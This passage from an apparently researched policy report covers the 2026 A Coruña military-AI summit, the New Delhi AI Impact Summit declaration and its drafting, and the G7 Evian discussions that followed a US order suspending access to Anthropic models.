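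It is impossible to tell which, because no draft of any of the three texts appears to be public. Public accounts of the bargaining are sparse. South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as an American declaration on military AI, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reflects on five regional consultations held the year before A Coruña. The other accounts are remarks to reporters by delegates and advisers, most of them unnamed.

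### Why fewer states signed

Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, advised on the REAIM process. She told Reuters that some governments at A Coruña were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. At Seoul, her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned Lee that "by going too fast, too soon," the organisers would run a very high risk of losing many countries.

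The Seoul text was much more specific than the one from The Hague, and about as many states signed it, so more specific wording does not automatically reduce the number of signatories. But the specifics at A Coruña may have been harder to accept because they concerned what each military should do internally. For example, a promise to test systems before buying them could affect a government's next contract.

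A change of government is the best explanation for the American refusal. The Biden administration signed at The Hague and Seoul, and the Trump administration did not sign at A Coruña. It had already voted against a UN resolution on military AI in October 2025, arguing that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. It has also suspended work on the American declaration that the Blueprint resembled. It evidently does not object to every international text on AI, since it signed the New Delhi declaration in the same month as the A Coruña summit. Just Security adds that the administration has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has a role for the UN.

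China had the same leadership throughout and stopped signing one summit earlier, so it needs a different explanation. Its preference for the UN is well documented. At The Hague, China recommended working through the UN, and it later voted for the resolution that the United States opposed. At A Coruña, the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, called for weapon systems to "always remain under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This wording is stronger than anything in the Pathways, so the paragraph on human judgement was probably not the obstacle. The nuclear sentence alone does not explain China's position either, because China still did not sign after the sentence was removed.

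The same article cites Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, who thought China found the principles vague and feared they would lock in Western countries' technological lead. Jin also wrote that China wanted to keep room for its own military AI. These are Jin's explanations, not official ones. The complaint about vagueness is the opposite of the discomfort Afina described.

Worsening relations between states probably matter most for the countries caught between them. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington or Beijing find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose.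 They note that the United States and China both sent substantially smaller delegations than they had sent to Seoul.

Spain's list of signatories gives this explanation mixed support. Most of the countries on it are European, including Denmark, which has the most at stake over Greenland, so tension with Washington did not put off European governments in general. But of the EU's 27 members, only Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are missing. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they had more reason than most to avoid irritating Washington. It is only an inference that this kept them from signing, and each may have had another reason.

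The summit's delay may also have reduced the number of signatures. Spain was originally due to host in the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum while they waited. Some observers blame competition from the new UN discussions on military AI. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, which lead REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship shows that they did not intend a rivalry, but a government that prefers the UN could still treat those discussions as a reason not to sign elsewhere.

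Wording, governments and alliances all changed between Seoul and A Coruña, so the totals alone are not enough to separate their effects. The American change of government explains one missing signature directly and probably several others indirectly, because it made allies uncertain. The more concrete wording gave hesitant governments another reason to wait. If the wording had been the main problem, the Seoul total should have fallen as well.

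### How Spain presented the result

Before the summit, Spain had said it was time to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. The ministry's closing press release, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), emphasises the size of the event, reporting more than 80 delegations and 1,500 registered participants. It gives no number of signatories and does not mention the Pathways. South Korea, by contrast, had announced its 61 supporters and called the Blueprint a collective achievement.

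The claim to have held the world's largest debate was overstated. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) had counted some 2,000 delegates at The Hague, and South Korea reported 1,952 participants at Seoul. The press release also states that Spain stressed human "control at all times", especially over the use of force. This position was closer to the Seoul text than to the one Spain had just published.

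Some of the planned ministers missed the closing session, though not in reaction to the low count. A storm forced Foreign Minister José Manuel Albares's plane back to Madrid, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Storm prevents Albares from participating in the world summit* (2026). A senior official, Alberto Ucelay, spoke in his place. He wanted governments to take the summit's conclusions into the UN debates, the Spanish Ministry of Defence (2026) reported in its magazine. That would bring the text to countries that had not signed it.

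Spain also kept the text open for signature after the summit. Its list later grew from 35 governments to 45, though most news coverage had used the closing-day figure. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, stressed that the recommendations lacked the support of a majority of the states present.

### A short list or a long one

At The Hague, the hosts won support from both the United States and China for the Call to Action by asking for very little. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported criticism that the text failed to address AI-guided drones, weapons that could kill with no human intervention, or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The text does list "unintended escalation" among worldwide concerns, but its signatories promised nothing specific about it.

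Horowitz and Kahn argue that REAIM should go ahead even with fewer states. Middle powers have led it from the beginning, and they can use it to share practices and help less experienced militaries whether or not the great powers take part. They say organisers should keep inviting the United States and China but should not worry about how much either participates. They argue that waiting for American policy to settle would leave armed forces to adopt AI under patchy rules or none. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, had made a similar point at Seoul, saying that "we will never have the whole world on board".

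This argument is strongest for measures that benefit a military even if its rivals ignore them. An army that tests a targeting system properly is less likely to hit its own troops or the wrong building. A legal review can stop a government from buying a weapon it could not lawfully use. Neither benefit depends on China or the United States signing, and a small group can compare methods in more detail than 60 governments could.

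In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson doubts that such agreements have much practical effect while the most powerful countries openly sideline them. Pearson points to the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza, and to the joint American and Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026, reportedly with the help of real-time location analysis. Spain's list includes only one of the governments fighting those wars, Ukraine's.

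Pearson's objection is strongest where one side's restraint could help the other. Brekelmans described this at A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear they will restrict themselves more than their adversaries will. A rule that a person must approve every strike slows the army that follows it. Crisis hotlines, which the Pathways also suggests governments consider, are of little use unless the likely opponent answers. On these subjects, even a vague text with China's signature might be more useful than a precise one without it, if it gave diplomats a basis for further talks.

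The Pathways does little to guarantee that its signatories are more committed, which supporters of a short list also assume. Its recommendations are invitations, softened by phrases such as "where appropriate" and "consistent with national security". It sets no deadline and does not require signatories to report what they have done. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) had made a related criticism of the previous text, that it would achieve little unless governments committed resources to it. The case for precision would be much stronger if the 45 signatories published their testing rules and legal review procedures.

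At informal UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, most states favoured a new process open to every country. China supported the idea, the United States stayed away, and Russia attended but called REAIM "destructive". Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might attract the United States and Russia by giving each a veto, though it would probably also lead to cautious texts.

The major powers have been more willing to fund discussion than to agree on wording. In October 2026 the head of UNIDIR said that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, had given money to its new centre on AI and security, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Kenya, which signed the Pathways, will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. RSIS had advised that a fourth summit might need to focus on implementing existing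 outcome documents rather than producing new ones.

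## New Delhi, February 2026: a declaration that the United States and China both signed

India hosted the fourth summit in the main series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. The United States and China both signed its declaration, though neither signed the text on military AI at A Coruña that month. Britain, which had joined the United States in refusing to sign in Paris a year earlier, also signed. India obtained these signatures with a text that contained almost no commitments and avoided nearly every subject that had reportedly deterred the United States in Paris.

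### The drafts in Brussels

As with the Paris statement, the best record of the drafting comes from the European Union. In mid-January the European Commission told member states that it intended to discuss a declaration with India, according to the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February the Council's secretariat sent national officials a full draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026, WK 2222/2026). The cover page refers to the "revised" declaration, so there was at least one earlier version.

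Three days later, governments received the same text again, this time for endorsement, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). According to the Council's register entry, the member states' ambassadors were due to decide on 18 February whether to approve it by written procedure, a vote by correspondence that they had also used for the Paris statement.

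On the evening of 20 February, MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) reported on a draft that the EU was considering. This was probably the draft of 10 February. MLex's summary quotes two phrases from the conclusion, and both are in the 10 February draft and in the final text that the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published.

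| Subject | Draft, 10 February 2026 | Final declaration, 21 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary and non-binding wording | "voluntary" ten times, "non-binding" three times | Same |
| Sovereignty | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" | Same |
| Safety and trust | A section on "Secure and Trusted AI"; the words "safety" and "risk" do not occur | Same |
| Sharing of resources | "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" | Same |
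| Energy | "the importance of developing energy efficient AI systems" | Same |
| New initiatives | Takes note of most of them and "recognizes" the rest | Same |
| Closing aims, also quoted by MLex | "advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI" | Same |
| Relation to other initiatives | "In complimentarily with" them | "In complementarity with" them |
| Number of participants | "participants from (number) countries" | "participants from countries" |

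India corrected the English but changed nothing of substance. It deleted the placeholder for the number of countries rather than filling it in. This left an odd sentence, but no one would have to change the text each time another government joined.

The Council marked both papers "LIMITE", which restricts their circulation, and the cover of the first describes it as intended for "a specific community of recipients". Both are now public, but it is unclear how they became so. The Council hosts the 10 February draft on its own document server, which suggests an official release more than a leak. It does release such papers, and stamped another restricted working paper, *Implementation of the GDC* (Council of the EU, 2026), as partially accessible to the public eleven days after its date. The New Delhi draft has no such stamp, and its release date is unknown. The German news outlet Table.Media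 hosts the paper of 13 February, which it could have received from an official or downloaded. Only MLex's copy looks like a leak, because MLex wrote that it had "obtained" a draft while governments were still considering it.

### What India left out

The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration's lack of obligations can't explain this, because the Paris statement was no more binding. The two texts differ much more in the subjects they cover. According to press reports, the Americans had wanted the Paris statement not to mention existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations, and disliked the language on multilateralism and inclusivity.

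The New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations or use the words "governance", "regulation", "inclusive" or "sustainable". The CEPA commentary on the summit points out that "risk" and "safety", which recur throughout the Bletchley text, are also absent. The signatories recognise AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but the remedy they give is efficient AI systems, which companies that pay for electricity already have a financial reason to want.

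The omission of "inclusive" is the most surprising, because India promoted the idea elsewhere. Government posters across Delhi said that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE", according to Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026). Inclusivity was also a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) by the advisory firm DGA Group. The firm believes that external pressure softened parts of the declaration, and says that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". It gives no source for either claim, and the new name was already in the draft of 10 February.

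The names of the summit's working groups offer some independent support. Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists seven groups, and the declaration has a section for each. Five of the section headings match the names of the groups. The other two do not:

- The group on "safe and trusted AI" became a section on "Secure and Trusted AI".
- The group on "inclusion for social empowerment" became a section on "Access for Social Empowerment".

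Someone had therefore avoided "safe" and "inclusion" by 10 February. Both changes would have pleased Washington, which had already removed "safety" from the name of its own AI institute. But India had co-chaired the Paris summit and seen the Americans refuse to sign, so it could have chosen the milder words without being asked. No compilation text or named official confirms whether Washington asked for them.

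India got its own priorities into the text. The signatories recognise that making AI resources cheaper and easier to get is critical to letting every country develop and use AI. They say that open-source applications can help AI spread, "where appropriate". The declaration then lists initiatives from the working groups, including a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of AI projects that other countries could copy, a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and a network of scientific institutions.

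The signatories did not commit to any of these. They "take note of" the charter, the collection of projects and the scientific network, a phrase that is neutral in UN usage. They "recognize the development of" the library, which is only slightly more favorable wording. DGA Group reported in late February that the library had not yet launched publicly.

This cautious wording may have helped with the EU as well. DGA Group says the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the initiatives because it thought they duplicated existing UN mechanisms. If so, the EU worried that India's initiatives would get in the way of the UN, while the United States worried about the UN having any role at all. Both could sign a text that merely took note of the initiatives and didn't mention the UN.

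### A day's delay and a growing list

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on Friday 20 February that there was "huge consensus on the declaration" but declined to give details. According to Perrigo, he expected at least 70 signatories and promised to release the text and the names on Saturday. According to an AFP story in Arab News, *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026), he said that more than 70 had already signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said.

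The text had still not appeared on Saturday afternoon, a day after people at the summit had expected it. The wording had been settled for at least eleven days, and only the list of signatories was unfinished. On Friday the European Commission had quoted the opening line in a press release, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), which said that the EU "will endorse" the text. ISAS, a research institute on South Asia at the National University of Singapore, still wrote at this stage that the declaration had yet to be finalised.

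India released both on Saturday. By 9.15 that evening, the state broadcaster was reporting 88 signatories in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The article also said that the benefits of AI must be "equitably" shared, although the declaration says only "shared".

News reports give at least four different totals, partly because the list kept growing and partly because some journalists counted only countries.

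| Date | Total | Countries | Organisations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 February | More than 70 | Not given | Not given | Vaishnaw's figure, without names |
| Saturday 21 February | 88 | 86 | 2 | First published total |
| By early Monday 23 February | 89 | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh joined |
| Tuesday 24 February | 91 | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica and Guatemala joined |
| Later | 92 | 90 | 2 | Colombia joined |

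The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw gave the breakdown of the first total. The "86 countries" in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) and the "88 countries and international organisations" in Indian reports therefore refer to the same list.

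MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reported 89 signatories just after midnight GMT on Monday. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) preserves a list of 89 that includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica, Guatemala or Colombia. The foreign ministry explained the rise to 91 on Tuesday, in a statement carried by Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list in the ministry's own copy has since grown to 92.

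The extra day was useful to India. On Friday Vaishnaw could give reporters only a count of signatories, in the seventies, without names. On Saturday he had 88, including the United States, China, Russia and the whole EU, and the first full reports could lead with them. Nobody has published the Friday list, so it is impossible to say who joined overnight. France had published its list during the Paris summit, and the absence of two countries dominated the news.

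Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but were missing from the final list in New Delhi, which attracted as little attention as Israel's absence from the first Paris list had. Israel, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines, which were missing in Paris, signed this time.

### Kratsios rejects global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and spoke on the Friday. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the governments present. The next day, the United States was listed as a signatory to a global declaration on AI.

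*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the full speech, helps explain the rejection. Kratsios complained that international forums were keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear", and his example was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had supported. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for centralised control. He thought the change in the summits' titles from "safety" to "action" to "impact" was good but perhaps mostly cosmetic.

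Speaking about the United States, he said that public trust in AI requires some regulation and that companies need to know what future rules will be. The administration wanted to update existing frameworks for particular uses and sectors, and was supporting legislators' work on a national one. He told other countries that AI governance "must be local" and warned them against regulation that would take away their ability to build and innovate.

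Kratsios spent the rest of the speech promoting American AI. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that no country could build everything itself, so each should quickly adopt the best components available, which in his view were American, while its own companies developed theirs. He announced a programme to include partner countries' AI companies in American export packages, and several new sources of finance. Volunteers from the Peace Corps, the American overseas service agency, would help governments use AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) repeats most of this and names the other senior delegates, who came from the State and Commerce departments.

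An American official could read the declaration without finding anything that contradicted the speech:

| Kratsios's position | Wording of the declaration |
|---|---|
| No global governance of AI | "international cooperation", without any body to direct it |
| No sacrifice of "national self-determination" | "while respecting national sovereignty" and "respecting national laws" |
| AI for the benefit of a country's own people | "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens" |
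| Rules that leave room to innovate | "industry-led voluntary measures" and "policy frameworks that enable innovation" |
| Faster adoption in developing countries | "Wide-scale adoption of AI" has "unprecedented potential" |

The last row also had a commercial side, because a declaration calling for AI to spread widely in poorer countries suits a government that has come to sell AI to them.

Kratsios told his audience that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The New Delhi declaration, which the United States signed, is itself almost purely symbolic. Neither his speech nor the White House announcement mentions the declaration, so he did not have to explain how signing it fit with his remark.

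Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the signature may show some American openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. This is plausible, but the United States declined to sign the Paris statement, which was also voluntary. It seems willing to join a voluntary text if the text leaves out the UN and language about risk, equity and climate.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with what it said a year earlier. Downing Street had complained that the Paris statement was unclear on global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration does not mention global governance, and on security it says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A government that had refused the Paris text for those reasons should have found this one worse. Its signature makes the other account of 2025 more likely, that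 London saw little point in a joint declaration unless Washington supported it too. It may also have decided that refusing to sign in Paris had done more harm than good.

### Who came to New Delhi

DGA Group reports that the summit had more than 300,000 registered delegates, over 500 sessions and more than 20 heads of government. S. Krishnan, a senior Indian official, told Brookings researchers that open attendance was a deliberate attempt to democratise the event. The researchers still thought it was more of a trade show than a policy conference, and Perrigo had a similar impression.

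*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that the leaders of Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended, along with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The speakers' list in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* shows that Britain sent David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Russia sent its minister for digital development. Russia had not taken part in the Bletchley summit. The list also includes Costa Rica's technology minister, though her country signed only after the summit.

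Kratsios was much less senior than Vance, who had led the American delegation in Paris, but this time the United States signed.

China had sent a vice premier to Paris, but Perrigo wrote that it was "all but absent" in New Delhi, and one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, which could explain some of the absences. Perrigo also describes China as India's strategic adversary, and DGA Group took the low turnout as a sign of geopolitical rivalry. No Chinese official has given a reason in the published accounts.

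China signed the declaration despite its absence from the summit, nearly the reverse of what it did at Seoul, where it sent representatives but did not sign. A country can do this only when negotiators settle the text before the meeting and the host collects names separately. China had little to lose by signing. Like the Paris statement, the declaration suited Beijing because it refers to sovereignty, development and open-source AI, and contains none of the Seoul ministers' language on dangerous models.

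### The companies and Pax Silica

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI were among those that signed a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contains two promises. The first is to build better evidence on AI's economic effects, including its effects on jobs and skills, by using anonymised data on how people use AI. The second concerns how well AI systems work across languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes a plan to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, with "flexibility" for each organisation in how it carries out the tests.

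DGA Group says the second promise extends safety testing to more languages. That would be useful, because a test in English may miss a failure that appears in Hindi. But it is a much smaller promise than the one companies made at Seoul, to hold back models that were too risky. Perrigo noted that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts on AI risk. The companies weren't formally released from the Seoul promises, but India did not ask at the summit how they were keeping them.

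The chief executives did talk about risk on stage. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and he mentioned the danger of a global totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. None of this appears in the declaration, which officials had finished by then.

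India and the United States made agreements with more practical content. On the Friday, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want secure supply chains for AI. Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says it covers semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. DGA Group also lists Australia, Greece, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain as members. India and the United States also issued a joint statement promising a global approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

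The declaration's wording made it possible for the United States to sign, and these agreements may help to explain why it did. The United States had got what it most wanted from India in separate texts, and refusing to sign the host's declaration the same weekend would have spoiled the occasion and gained nothing. In Paris, Vance had come to attack European regulation, and the United States had nothing comparable at stake with France. No source says that India traded the agreements for the American signature.

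India's decision to join Pax Silica, an American supply chain group, fits less comfortably with its claim to stand between the two AI powers. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*) that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China. India joined the group that week but also got China to sign its declaration, evidently believing it could do both.

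### Was the text too thin to matter?

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who had also criticised Bletchley, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature counted against it, arguing that if a government that had refused to sign in Paris could accept this agenda, the AI industry must approve of it.

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the declaration lacks enforceable safety standards, a shared research agenda and any mechanism for dealing with bias, misuse of surveillance or lost jobs. On jobs, the signatories take note of some principles for retraining workers. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of job losses, to which India's large technology workforce may be especially exposed.

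The signatories include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran, Israel and the United States. Israel and the United States attacked Iran a week after India published the declaration. These governments could sign the same text because it required little of them and did not address anything they disagreed about.

DFRLab also makes the best case for the declaration. The earlier summits did not produce binding standards either, and were not meant to. Their value lay in practical results, such as the British safety institute that came out of Bletchley. By that standard, a bland declaration does no harm if the summit also produces something useful. But the British institute soon had staff and models to test, whereas most of the New Delhi initiatives were frameworks, platforms and guides that the signatories merely noted. The largest concrete results were commercial pledges for AI infrastructure from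 two Indian conglomerates, $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from Adani. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put a "$200 billion boost" in the headline next to the declaration.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was milder than Kak. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was that they existed at all. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House thought the main problem was getting countries and companies to talk to each other, given how much they are competing. On this view, a weak text that everyone signs keeps the talks going until governments are ready to use them.

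Nearly all frontier AI systems come from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment sees no "forcing function" that would make either country coordinate with the rest of the world. If he is right, going from 70 signatories to 92 added very little. Only the United States and China had much bearing on frontier AI, and neither accepted any limits on it.

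India probably had no stronger text that the Americans would have signed. Judging by Kratsios's speech, they would almost certainly have refused anything like the Paris language on the UN, and the French had already tried publishing a text without them. India had to choose between this declaration and a somewhat firmer one without the country that has most of the leading companies. It also had its own reasons to want many signatories, since a long list raised its standing as a host and it was more interested in spreading AI than in restraining it.

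Later penholders can now reuse phrases that the United States, China, Russia and the EU have all accepted, including the statement that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust". But the declaration may also make their work harder, because a host that wants to put "safety", "risk" or the United Nations back into a summit text will have to explain why they are needed when some 90 governments recently signed a declaration without them.

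## Evian, Geneva and Shanghai, June and July 2026: what each host chose to publish

Between mid-June and mid-July 2026, France, the United Nations and China each hosted a high-level meeting that dealt with AI. None of them ended with a declaration like the one from New Delhi. The G7 leaders at Evian adopted nine statements, none mainly about AI, and President Emmanuel Macron described an agreement on frontier models in his own words. In Geneva, two co-chairs summarised the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China issued a chair's statement in its own name in Shanghai, and 29 countries separately signed an agreement to found an international organisation.

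| Date in 2026 | Text or announcement | Who had to accept it | Content on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | G7 statement on growth | The seven members | A request that finance ministers and cyber experts discuss frontier models |
| 17 June | Macron's closing remarks at Evian | Nobody else | A planned "platform" for democracies to set common standards |
| After 7 July | Co-chairs' summary, Geneva | The two co-chairs | Four areas of "emerging convergence" |
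| 16 July | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | The 29 signatories | A new body to help developing countries build and use AI |
| 17 July | Chair's statement, Shanghai | China | Fifteen points, including a call for guardrails on frontier models |

### The American order before Evian

On Friday 12 June, three days before the G7 summit opened, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To ensure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department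 had sent the letter containing the order.

The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no written details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

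The governments going to Evian were worried instead about losing access to Mythos, which is designed to find flaws in computer code and so can help defend a bank's systems or attack them. Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including water and power suppliers, use it to check their own systems, until Washington's order ended that access overnight. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said in SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* that the episode showed how Europe, Canada and others could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position".

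### The "trusted partners" idea

The Financial Times was the first to report that governments were discussing a way around the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) gave more detail on 16 June, citing three diplomatic sources. The United States would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban and let them use the most advanced American models.

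The first of the three sources said that delegates had raised the idea with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of Monday's opening dinner. The second said the partners could be countries or companies. The third confirmed that no statement on the subject was expected at Wednesday's session on technology.

Other reporting also relied on unnamed diplomats. The National quoted sources who called the talks "delicate and evolving" and argued that a scheme for trusted partners would help stop China from catching up. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) cited a single diplomat familiar with Macron's thinking as the source for his plan to push for European access.

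The European governments had an obvious reason to publicise the idea before their leaders met President Donald Trump, so they may have planted some of these disclosures. The American side was more guarded. In the updated version of their report, Rose and colleagues quote an unnamed White House official, who said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and still had to address its security concerns.

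The published accounts leave the main terms open, including who would choose the partners, what they would have to promise and whether Washington could later exclude one. American policy already used the phrase "trusted partners". An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers would show their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

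### What Macron and Altman asked for

The leaders met the technology executives over a working lunch on 17 June, where France seated the executives among the heads of government. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Macron sat next to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Heads of smaller AI companies from France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and Canada also came. Several executives had their own meetings with Macron, with official photographs.

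*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings account of the three meetings, calls the invitation "unprecedented". That is true of AI executives, but *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) points out that G7 leaders held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under a French president.

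Macron asked Washington to share the newest models, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also wanted the United States and other democracies to regulate frontier models together, starting with cooperation between their security agencies. He called the order "strictly nationalist" but thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models. He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

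Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. Hassabis also wanted a standards body, and said the United States should lead it.

After the lunch, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, connected the two requests. He hoped that common standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that he also said the United States would lead the process. Altman made a similar case in the Financial Times two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global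 AI standards* (2026) reports that he now explicitly called for a "US-led" forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

This would have met only part of Macron's request. Allies would have got access to the models, but on terms set in a forum led by the government that had just cut them off. OpenAI also stood to gain, since a country that met the standards would be a safer export market.

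Much of what is known about the closed lunch came from OpenAI. The company released excerpts of Altman's speech, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), and Lehane briefed reporters afterwards. The other companies did not immediately answer Axios's questions. An OpenAI official was also the source for the report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis. Lehane described a "coalescing" of countries and companies around the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere and also attended, was vaguer: "I think the consensus was we need something."

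### What the G7 leaders adopted

In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, the French president listed the nine statements the G7 leaders had adopted unanimously. Their subjects included geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and drug trafficking. AI appears in the statement on growth and in the call on protecting minors online.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, particularly in finance. They also ask a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information, "as appropriate", in light of recent developments in frontier models. The leaders do not mention Anthropic, the American order or trusted partners. Stargardter's report describes them as pledging closer coordination on frontier AI,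 a generous reading of a request for more discussion.

The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) is more concrete. The leaders say providers of conversational AI should develop default safety settings for children, with parental controls and ways to check a user's age. They also support research on how AI models affect minors' safety.

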